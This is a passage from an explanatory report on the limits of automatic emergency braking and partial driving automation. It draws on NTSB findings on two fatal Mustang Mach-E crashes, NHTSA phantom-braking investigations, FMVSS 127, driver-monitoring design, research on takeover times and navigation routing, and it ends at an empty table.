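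Ford also told the board that it would not expect current AEB using radar and cameras to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car is traveling at high speed in the dark. The cruise control and AEB are therefore likely to fail in the same situation, and a driver who regards them as two layers of protection would then get very little protection from either.

### What the Philadelphia car recorded

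One of the two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated shows how these thresholds worked in practice. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The crash killed the Elantra's driver and the driver of the car in front of it. Neither the Mustang nor its driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, braked.

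The car stored its combined radar and camera data every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system registered a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right. This was probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, the system registered no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet away, but with a confidence of 0. It never requested emergency braking. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether the warning sounded.

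By 0.4 seconds before impact, the certainty threshold hardly mattered. The brakes would have taken half of that time to build force, and braking for the other half would have reduced the car's speed by only about 4 mph. To stop from 72 mph, the car had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact, when it was still tracking the other car.

One second before impact, the forward camera took a small, coarse image in which investigators could see a vehicle about 100 feet away in the Ford's lane, but the camera software reported no threat. If the Ford had braked fully at that moment, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 53 mph. If it had been traveling at 45 mph, the speed limit in that work zone, it could have stopped in that distance.

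The NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone, which manufacturers often don't trust for stationary objects. The short record fits this explanation, but the board could not establish when the swerving car left the lane, so it could not tell how long the Ford's sensors had a clear view of the Elantra.

Lack of a clear view is a less convincing explanation for the other crash, in San Antonio a week earlier. The road there gave a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and the stationary Honda probably had some of its lights on. The Ford again neither warned nor braked. More time does not help if the software never identifies the object ahead with enough certainty to respond.

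### Investigations of phantom braking

Drivers complain far more often about needless braking, which they call phantom braking. NHTSA has opened three large investigations of it in Teslas and Hondas. The one with the most reports covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates.

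Adaptive cruise control and Tesla's driver assistance, not AEB, caused those complaints. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The problem partly coincided with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

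NHTSA found no crashes and closed the case in June 2026 without a recall, citing the low hazard to drivers. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The Honda complaints are about emergency braking itself, which Honda calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million cars in February 2022. In April 2024 it widened the investigation to around 3 million and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Carrier Management's higher figure of 2,876 complaints probably includes reports that drivers made to Honda. A smaller investigation covers the Honda Insight and Passport, for which NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475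 reports after removing duplicates.

| Cars | System that braked | Reports | Crashes alleged | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control and driver assistance | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| About 3 million Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | 2,876 | 47 | Open in spring 2026 |
| 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 475 | 3 | Open in late 2025, no recall |

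GearCrushers' *Honda Sued Over Phantom Braking in CR-V and Accord*, a report on a car news site, gives the status of the CR-V and Accord case. The status of the Insight and Passport case comes from *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), a page on a car complaints site.

These counts do not show how often the cars brake falsely. If 3 million Hondas each covered 20,000 km a year and braked falsely once every 10,000 km, they would make 6 million false stops a year. A few thousand reports over several years could mean that the true rate is far lower, or that almost nobody reports a needless stop that ends harmlessly. Publicity also affects how many people complain. NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around the time of a recall, news stories and the opening of its own investigation.

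The crash counts are more informative because drivers are more likely to report a crash. There were no crashes among 25,900 Tesla reports and 47 among 2,876 Honda reports. One likely reason for the difference is how hard the cars braked. Slowing by 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 0.34 g, which leaves a following driver some time to respond, whereas one Honda CR-V owner described "hard, emergency-level braking" on a clear road.

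A car could ease this trade-off by braking gently when it is fairly confident and fully when it is nearly certain. Braking at 0.3 g for one second takes between 6 and 7 mph off a car travelling at 62 mph and shortens the distance needed for a later full stop by about 26 feet. If the hazard turns out to be a shadow, the driver behind only has to react to mild slowing.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the braking system and its limits. In July 2026, however, it announced new software for Accords from 2018 to 2020 and most CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019. Blank (2026), in *Product Update*, told Honda dealers that the cars might slow unexpectedly because of "software programming issues". American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), the first version of the repair instructions, gave the same explanation. A week later, Honda revised those instructions to say that the update would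 "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the car slows.

Honda called this a product update and did not recall the cars. Changing when a car brakes can affect both how often it misses a hazard and how often it brakes when there is none. Without test results for both errors, owners cannot tell whether the new software is better or just less sensitive.

A class action over the same models began in 2018 and lasted more than eight years, according to Carscoops. The jury sided with Honda. Honda argued in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald that the allegations "did not reflect the common real-world performance" of the system. That may well be true, but there could still be a real problem, because a driver would rarely experience a false stop even at a rate of one per 10,000 km.

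### Which error drivers cope with better

The harm of each error also depends on what the driver does next. In one simulator experiment, three groups of drivers met nine hazards that were not life-threatening. One group had AEB that tended to miss hazards, one had AEB that tended to brake falsely, and one had AEB that worked perfectly. A pedestrian then appeared in the road, and the system failed to detect them. Drivers who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian more successfully than either other group.

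*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) compared the same three kinds of system with 48 drivers in a simulated suburb. Drivers were again more vigilant with the less sensitive system and did better when it failed in a potentially fatal situation. They performed worse with more automation, regardless of which error the system was more likely to make. The paper describes its cars as Level 3, but drivers had to watch for failures, which is closer to Level 2 on the SAE scale.

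These results fit Bainbridge's and Homendy's concern that people stop watching a system that works. They are weaker evidence that cars should be built to miss more. In the first experiment, the final failure was a miss, so drivers who had already experienced misses had practised for that test. A final test in which the car braked hard for no reason might have favoured the drivers who were used to false activations.

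Real drivers would also get almost no such practice. In the earlier illustration, someone who drives 20,000 km a year meets one real emergency every five years. Even if the system missed half of them, the driver would see a miss only once a decade, and it might be fatal. The same driver would experience two false activations a year. A high threshold therefore cannot keep people alert as it did in the simulator, where failures came minutes apart. Showing drivers a few misses in a simulator or on a test track might keep them alert more safely, if the effect lasts.

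Engineers can also choose which false activations to reduce first. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study trusted alarms with a visible cause much more than alarms that seemed random. If this also applies to braking, a needless stop for a van turning off the road should damage trust less than a needless stop for a shadow. Both stops are equally dangerous to the driver behind.

### The US standard

Congress ordered a federal braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The standard limits both failures to brake and unnecessary braking. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, whether it is stationary, slower or braking, and must avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. The requirements apply in the dark with low-beam headlights on, when the Ford system was least likely to make a confident detection.

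To limit false activations, the standard requires cars to drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests are sensible because metal in the road produces a strong radar echo and parked cars look like obstacles. But two manoeuvres on a test track provide almost no evidence about an error that may happen once in thousands of kilometres. A car that falsely brakes once per 10,000 km on average has a 5% chance of covering 30,000 km without doing so. Testers would therefore need at least 30,000 varied kilometres without a false activation to be reasonably sure that a car falsely brakes less than once per 10,000 km. Carmakers could collect this evidence from cars already on the road.

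The standard therefore tests for misses much more severely than for false activations. A manufacturer that doesn't want to pay for better sensors could lower the threshold for braking instead. This would help its cars in the collision tests but cause more needless stops, which the track tests may not catch.

*Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, from the American motoring organisation AAA, shows how much cars still had to improve when NHTSA issued the rule. On a closed course, 2024 models avoided every collision at up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models from the same makers avoided 51%. Three of the four newer cars also avoided a collision at 45 mph, but all three crashed when AAA tested them at 55 mph.

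This is a very small sample, and nobody had required the cars to pass at 55 mph. The tested models lacked systems that could do so, but manufacturers may have been able to build them. AAA also recommends earlier collision warnings. This means setting a lower threshold for warnings than for braking, so that the driver has time to deal with hazards the system has not yet confirmed.

### The proposed delay

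In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and refused the carmakers' other requests. Two months later, it postponed the effective date of those small changes. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a lawsuit and a freeze by the new administration then left carmakers unsure when and in what form the standard would apply.

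On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The document is a notice of proposed rulemaking, open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, although the title of the press release says that the department "extends" the mandate. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) correctly reports the change as a proposal. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

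NHTSA's main reason is that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. This agrees with AAA's results and with what Ford told the NTSB. But NHTSA's announcement doesn't give the number of cars that failed, their speeds, or how badly they failed. A car that touches the target at 3 mph would fail, as would a car that never brakes, but probably only the first would be ready by 2029.

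The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add checks that a car can detect a fault in its own braking system and alert the driver. NHTSA requests data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risk of false activations. The answers could affect both the content of the standard and its date, which is why Chase, on behalf of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, asks NHTSA not to weaken the standard.

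She calls the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and carmakers had more than five years to comply. That figure is weaker support than it looks, since a car can have AEB that works well at 35 mph and fails at 55. Her argument about the harm of waiting is stronger. She cites NHTSA's own estimate that the standard would save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year, and cars sold during the two extra years will stay on the road long after 2031.

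A two-year delay would be easier to justify if NHTSA used it to measure false activations. The delay will not settle the agency's dispute with carmakers unless carmakers have to report how often their cars brake unnecessarily.

### European rules and consumer tests

European cars can legally brake later at higher speeds, because United Nations Regulation 152 allows some contact from 38 km/h upwards. A system that may hit the car ahead at a reduced speed can start braking later, with better evidence, than one that must avoid contact entirely. This should mean fewer false activations but more damage in real emergencies, though confirming it would require comparable data on false activations from Europe and North America.

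Consumer tests also push carmakers to do better than the law requires. The US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) all rate cars on how they respond to a stopped vehicle. The NTSB compared these tests when it examined the Ford crashes.

| Rule or test | Highest speed toward a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| US NCAP, when Ford built the cars | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for warnings |
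| IIHS | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in April 2025 |
| UN Regulation 152 | 37 mph, with some contact allowed from 24 mph |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127 | 62 mph without contact, 90 mph for braking to begin |

Euro NCAP also tests what happens when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle two or three seconds away, much as may have happened in Philadelphia. But it runs this test only up to 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving, so radar can more easily distinguish it from a sign or a bridge.

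The Mach-E did well in all three organisations' tests. A buyer could reasonably have taken those ratings as evidence that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle, and at town speeds it probably would have. Both fatal crashes happened at speeds more than 20 mph above the highest at which any of the three had tested the car against a stopped vehicle.

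## Whether a supervising driver can take over in time

When a car in partial automation fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, as both Mach-Es did, only its driver can prevent the crash. In its manual, Ford makes this the driver's job and tells owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times. Both cars recorded where their drivers seemed to be looking just before impact.

### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

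The driver was a 44-year-old man on his way home to Houston. He had bought his Mustang Mach-E new and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024 he was in the centre lane of Interstate 10, with BlueCruise steering and holding about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. The screen in the middle of the dashboard showed the directions he was following to a charging station.

A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the Ford's lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas limit for drunk driving. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at the Ford's speed the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Ahead of the Ford, a woman driving a Chevrolet without any automation noticed the Honda late but quickly changed lanes and missed it. By her estimates, she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later.

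The Ford alerted its driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five continuous seconds. It also recorded where he was looking during the last five seconds before impact. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Dashboard screen | 548 feet |
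| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 394 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Dashboard screen | 351 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Dashboard screen | 131 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 22 feet |

He looked at the road for one second out of the five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. At 75 mph, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 3.4 seconds of warning to stop in time. When he looked up with 3.6 seconds left, he could have stopped short of the Honda only if he had recognised it almost at once. If he had taken two seconds to respond, he would have hit it at about 32 mph. When he next looked at the road, he had 1.6 seconds left, which was too little to start braking, though he might still have swerved.

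Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

He may have believed it. Each of his last three looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance at a device in the car, but only the whole pattern of glances shows how little of the road he was seeing.

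### What was different in Philadelphia

In the Philadelphia crash eight days later, the Ford's camera system recorded the driver, a 23-year-old woman, as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding an object that looks like a phone. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

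She also had less time. Because the road curved, the stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds at her speed of 71 to 72 mph, compared with nearly eight at the work zone's 45 mph limit. The car just ahead of her, which swerved around the Elantra, left her even less time to see them.

The board found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the board attributed the failure to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, overreliance and misuse of the system. It listed the driver's speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's poor integration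 of its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise.

The board partly inferred overreliance, since it did not get to interview either driver. People also stare at navigation screens in cars with no automation, but a car without lane centring soon drifts, which gives the driver a reason to look up. The Mach-E stayed in its lane at a steady speed. The San Antonio driver also knew the system and had just received two alerts, so the board's explanation is convincing for that crash.

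BlueCruise's role in the Philadelphia crash is harder to judge, because a drunk driver speeding at 3 a.m. is dangerous in any car. About 30% of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023 involved alcohol-impaired drivers. The board repeated its recommendation that NHTSA require new cars to detect such drivers and stop or limit their driving. NHTSA had already missed the legal deadline for a rule on this technology.

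### What driver monitoring measures

Driver monitoring can only measure signs of attention. Older systems mostly used a sensor that detects when the driver applies turning force to the steering wheel. The sensor can detect that someone is touching the wheel, but not what they are looking at. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car detected such force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that its partial automation was on. Drivers often don't hold the wheel even when they are supposed to. In a 2025 road study by Mueller and others, cited by the NTSB, drivers got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

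In hands-free mode, the Ford instead used a camera on the steering column. Software estimated the driver's head position and eye direction, and matched them to zones such as the windscreen, the dashboard screen and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counted as attentive. After the driver looked elsewhere for five seconds, the car showed a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

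The five-second timer reset whenever the camera detected even a brief look at the road. In the last five seconds in San Antonio, the timer never passed 1.6 seconds. The driver was looking away 80% of the time, but the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. He could have continued this way for miles without another alert.

Keeping a running total of the time spent looking away avoids this problem. Euro NCAP's test requires an alert when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for four of every five seconds, so his total would have reached ten seconds after about 12.5 seconds, and none of his looks at the road was long enough to reset it. Euro NCAP also requires an alert when the driver looks away for three seconds without a break, compared with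 Ford's five.

The board calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This slightly overstates the proportion, because the long look away that triggered the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. Even so, he had probably looked away for about ten seconds by the second alert, so a system that kept a running total of time spent looking away might have alerted him earlier. This is uncertain because the car did not record whether he looked at the road for two seconds in between.

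An earlier alert might not have saved the Honda's driver either. The second alert came eight seconds before impact, more than twice the time needed to respond and stop. The Ford's driver only had to look at the road briefly to clear it. A monitoring system therefore has to detect distraction and also make sure that the driver keeps watching after an alert, or slow the car if the driver doesn't.

The Ford's camera could also register a driver as watching the road when the driver was looking at an object in the same line of sight, and Ford had not designed it to detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment. A more basic limit is that a camera cannot show whether a driver who is looking at a hazard has understood it or intends to act. The board cites research by Victor and others (2018) showing that drivers may see a hazard and still wait for the car to deal with it.

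### How long it takes to resume control

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3 cars, which ask the driver to take over when necessary. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on how much notice drivers need. Researchers generally measure takeover time from the car's request, but they disagree about when it ends. Some end it when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues end it at the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or more than 10% pressure on the brake pedal.

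Takeover time can be measured up to the driver's return to the controls or up to the first deliberate input, and the choice matters. According to Liang and colleagues, the time to return to the controls changes little between situations, because getting ready to drive is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input varies a great deal, because the driver has to decide what to do.

The main meta-analysis, by Zhang and others (2019), combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers averaged about 1.1 seconds. Simulators and real cars can give quite different results, so 2.72 seconds is only a rough guide.

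At 75 mph, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond needs about 4.6 seconds to stop for a stationary car. The San Antonio driver had nearly three times that long if we count from when the Honda came into view. But an average is a poor basis for a safety limit because some drivers take much longer to take over, and a car that allowed only the average time would leave many drivers with too little.

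Drivers also start steering or braking before they fully understand the traffic around them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises three earlier experiments on how much notice works best. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of notice but most safely with seven. In another, they reacted best overall with six seconds, and in the third they were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. The experiments measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable. But they show that a fast reaction is a poor measure of a good takeover, since a driver can turn the wheel sharply within two seconds and hit a car in the next lane.

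*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses showing that drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of notice they get. A driver who gets ten seconds instead of five therefore takes 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to act but still has at least 3.5 seconds more left afterwards than with five. Liang and colleagues warn that very long notice can backfire because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

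An alert may not draw the driver's eyes to the road at first. In a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others, drivers spent 41% of their time looking at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% when driving themselves. When the car signaled them to take over, the share of their gaze on the instruments temporarily rose to 40%. This is natural, since the instruments show what the driver needs to do, but it leaves less time to find the hazard.

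In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The participants had no phone or other task to distract them, but they still looked at the car's tablet display for long periods when the automation was on. When driving manually, they watched the road consistently. The tablet showed upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so it was relevant to the drive, but looking at it still took their eyes off the road.

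### When the car does not ask

A Level 2 car may not alert the driver to take over, because it may not detect that it has missed something. Researchers call this a silent failure. The driver then takes over only after noticing the problem, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may never notice it. Results from Level 3 experiments leave out this delay, so they underestimate how long a takeover takes in a Level 2 car.

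A takeover request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations at the limits of their lane-keeping systems. One car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest average response in the meta-analysis took longer, at 0.69 seconds.

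Drivers may not realise how much their attention has slipped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in Australia. People covered about six kilometres with and without automation and rated their awareness of the situation. With automation, they rated their awareness higher but travelled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as another car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

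Downes's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the delay, so the result is hard to judge. If it is right, it would explain how the San Antonio driver could sincerely say he had been paying attention. It would also mean that asking drivers whether they are ready to take over is a bad way to find out.

Even experiments on silent failures may overestimate how well drivers take over. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car failed in every automated trial, heading for the side of a motorcycle without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. Telling them was reasonable, since hiding the risk entirely would be hard to justify, but a participant who expects the car to fail will watch more closely than an owner whose car has worked for 12,000 miles.

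Better displays might help drivers notice failures sooner. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays that appeared to lie over the road ahead, with 48 people in a simulator. Displays designed to help drivers anticipate what would happen next improved takeovers after silent failures, apparently by making drivers more aware of the situation. This approach seems promising because it keeps the driver's eyes on the road. However, a display that depends on the car's own sensors can't mark a hazard they have missed. The driver has to notice, for example, that the car ahead is unmarked and realize that the sensors haven't detected it.

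### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers often take over from partial automation, and most of these takeovers are uneventful. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The recordings came from openpilot, software associated with the company comma.ai that can either drive a car or record while the manufacturer's system drives. About two-thirds of the takeovers were from manufacturers' systems. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the automation switched off.

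Many takeovers happen for routine reasons, such as turning off the road or stopping at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. These drivers decided to take control without waiting for the car to hand it over, and their braking or steering usually switched the system off a fraction of a second later.

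Drivers also seem to have compared the car's driving with their own. Wang and Zhou modeled how drivers brake after taking over, then used the model to estimate how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model estimated a person would. Including this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, but the link makes sense, since an attentive driver will notice when the car brakes later than expected.

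The danger continued briefly after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. It typically took about two seconds for the situation to return to what it had been or for the car to stop closing.

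This sounds more alarming than it is, because a falling time to collision does not always mean that the driver is braking too little. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the time to collision rises only when

> braking > closing speed² / gap

A driver closing at 20 mph on a vehicle 150 feet ahead will hit it in 5.1 seconds if neither changes speed. Braking at more than 0.18 g makes this time to collision rise immediately, but half as much braking is enough to avoid a crash. If the driver brakes at 0.12 g, the time to collision falls at first, but the car still stops closing with room to spare.

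Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that looked critical for safety. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. The lowest time to collision after the takeover was below two seconds in 40% of these. In about 30%, the car's recorded data omitted a vehicle that was visible on the video, showed it late or didn't match the video in some other way. The recordings can't establish whether the sensors or something else caused the mismatch, but these look like cases in which the car might not have reacted properly and a driver who was watching did.

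The study shows that people can supervise these systems, often with little time to spare. But it includes only takeovers that happened, so it cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they needed to. People who install or use openpilot may also know more about automation than most owners do.

### Making drivers watch

If drivers can take over when they are watching the road, one remedy is to make sure they watch it. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short looks away from the road, detects whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and repeats alerts quickly enough to bring the driver's eyes back to the road. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in new vehicles.

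Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. The requirement has applied to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes, and it tests whether they detect phone use and long or repeated looks away. In the United States, the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop a driver-monitoring standard with SAE International. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA continued the research alone, presenting some first results in November 2025.

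The European tests are good evidence that carmakers can build stricter monitoring, but they measure how well a system detects distraction in a test, not how many crashes it prevents. In the United States, Consumer Reports began rating partial automation in 2023 and IIHS in 2024, and they have reached different conclusions about some of the same vehicles. Neither tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stopped car. Euro NCAP began testing this in 2024, at speeds up to 81 mph, too late to cover the 2022 Mach-E.

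The rest of the car's design can also work against monitoring. Reagan and others (2025), whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers did far more unrelated tasks with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same maker. A smoother system is more pleasant to use but gives drivers more reason to stop watching the road. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving.

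Carmakers could instead leave drivers something to do. Some systems centre the car in its lane less precisely and let the driver steer along with them. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers were more engaged when steering was shared in this way. This approach is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since the driver keeps practising and can feel that the car is imperfect. But it cannot help in hands-free driving, and buyers may well see it as a worse product.

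### Limiting where and how fast the systems run

A slower car gives its driver more time to respond. At 45 mph in Philadelphia, a driver who responded in 1.5 seconds would have needed 2.7 of the nearly eight seconds available. Even a driver who was slow to notice the hazard would have had a reasonable chance of responding in time.

Ford limits hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways with separate entrances and exits. The NTSB approves of this because the car enforces the limit instead of relying on the driver to remember it. But the hands-free version stays available in work zones unless a lane is closed or too narrow. The version that requires hands on the wheel works at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings. At that speed, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs more than 700 feet to stop on a dry road.

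The board asked Ford to let BlueCruise run only when AEB is on, and to further restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines covering all manufacturers, including maximum speeds based on what each car's systems can handle. Its other recommendations concern crash recording and reporting.

These limits would help most in a crash like the one in Philadelphia. In San Antonio the driver was about 5 mph over the speed limit, on a straight highway of the kind Ford had approved, and he had 12 seconds to react. To prevent that crash, Ford would have had to set a maximum speed low enough for its sensors to reliably recognise a stopped car at night. That would probably be well below normal highway speed, and drivers would have little use for hands-free driving at such a low speed.

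### Removing the supervising driver

A driverless car avoids the problem of supervision because nobody inside has to take over. Level 3 automation only partly avoids it, since the driver must still respond to takeover requests.

The best-known evidence for removing the supervising driver comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This comparison is much stronger than one based on miles per crash in a supervised car, because no driver was there to correct the system's mistakes.

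Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Its figure also depends on how well the human drivers it chose for comparison match its cars in where and when they drive. But even if human drivers on the same trips had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, its cars would still have had 64% fewer than those drivers.

Most of the doubt is about roads like those where the Fords crashed. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets. A human driver would probably have understood at once what the patrol cars were doing, and a supervising driver is supposed to provide that kind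 of judgement.

A car such as the Mach-E also would not match Waymo's results if its driver stopped supervising. Waymo designed its cars to drive without help, whereas the Ford's systems showed no sign of responding to the Honda in San Antonio, so the Ford would still have hit it with nobody at the wheel.

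## Reliance on navigation, where the driver has time to check

Navigation gives drivers far more time to use their judgement than emergency braking does. A spoken instruction half a mile before an exit gives them 29 seconds at 62 mph, whereas automatic brakes have to act 1.6 seconds before impact. In 29 seconds a driver can read the signs and decide to ignore the instruction. Some people still follow directions into danger, including some who had hours to reconsider.

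### How a route becomes an instruction

A navigation map is a network of junctions and the stretches of road between them, with details of each stretch such as its length, speed limit, surface and the height of any bridge over it. The car's receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from satellites. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The position is usually right to within several metres, but two roads can be closer together than that, so the software shifts the position to the nearest likely road, a step called map matching.

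To compare routes, the software estimates how long each stretch will take:

> travel time = length / expected speed + expected delay

Live traffic data change the expected speed and the delay. The search method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 works outward from the car. It takes the junction that the car can reach soonest, adds the travel time of each road leading out of it, and keeps each new total that is lower than the best so far for the junction at the end of that road. It then repeats this with the next soonest junction. Once the destination is the next soonest, no quicker route can exist. Faster versions compare more roads in a second than a person could in a day. The software then turns the route into instructions and times each one by the distance to the turn.

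A route search can work correctly and still choose a bad road if the map data is wrong. Suppose a paved road of 20 miles takes 24 minutes at 50 mph, and a dirt track to the same place is only 10 miles long. If the map doesn't record the track's surface and assumes 40 mph, the track appears to take 15 minutes, so the search chooses it. At a realistic 15 mph it takes 40 minutes, and after heavy rain an ordinary car may not get through at all. A search for the quickest route favours roads whose travel times the map underestimates, so these errors do not average out. Even a road that no longer exists can look like a shortcut.

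### What went wrong in 158 incidents

Nobody keeps an official count of accidents involving navigation. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, searched a news database instead, as public health researchers sometimes do for rare events that journalists tend to cover. They found 158 separate incidents in English-language stories from 2010 onwards. Of these, 44 were fatal, killing 52 people in total.

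| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
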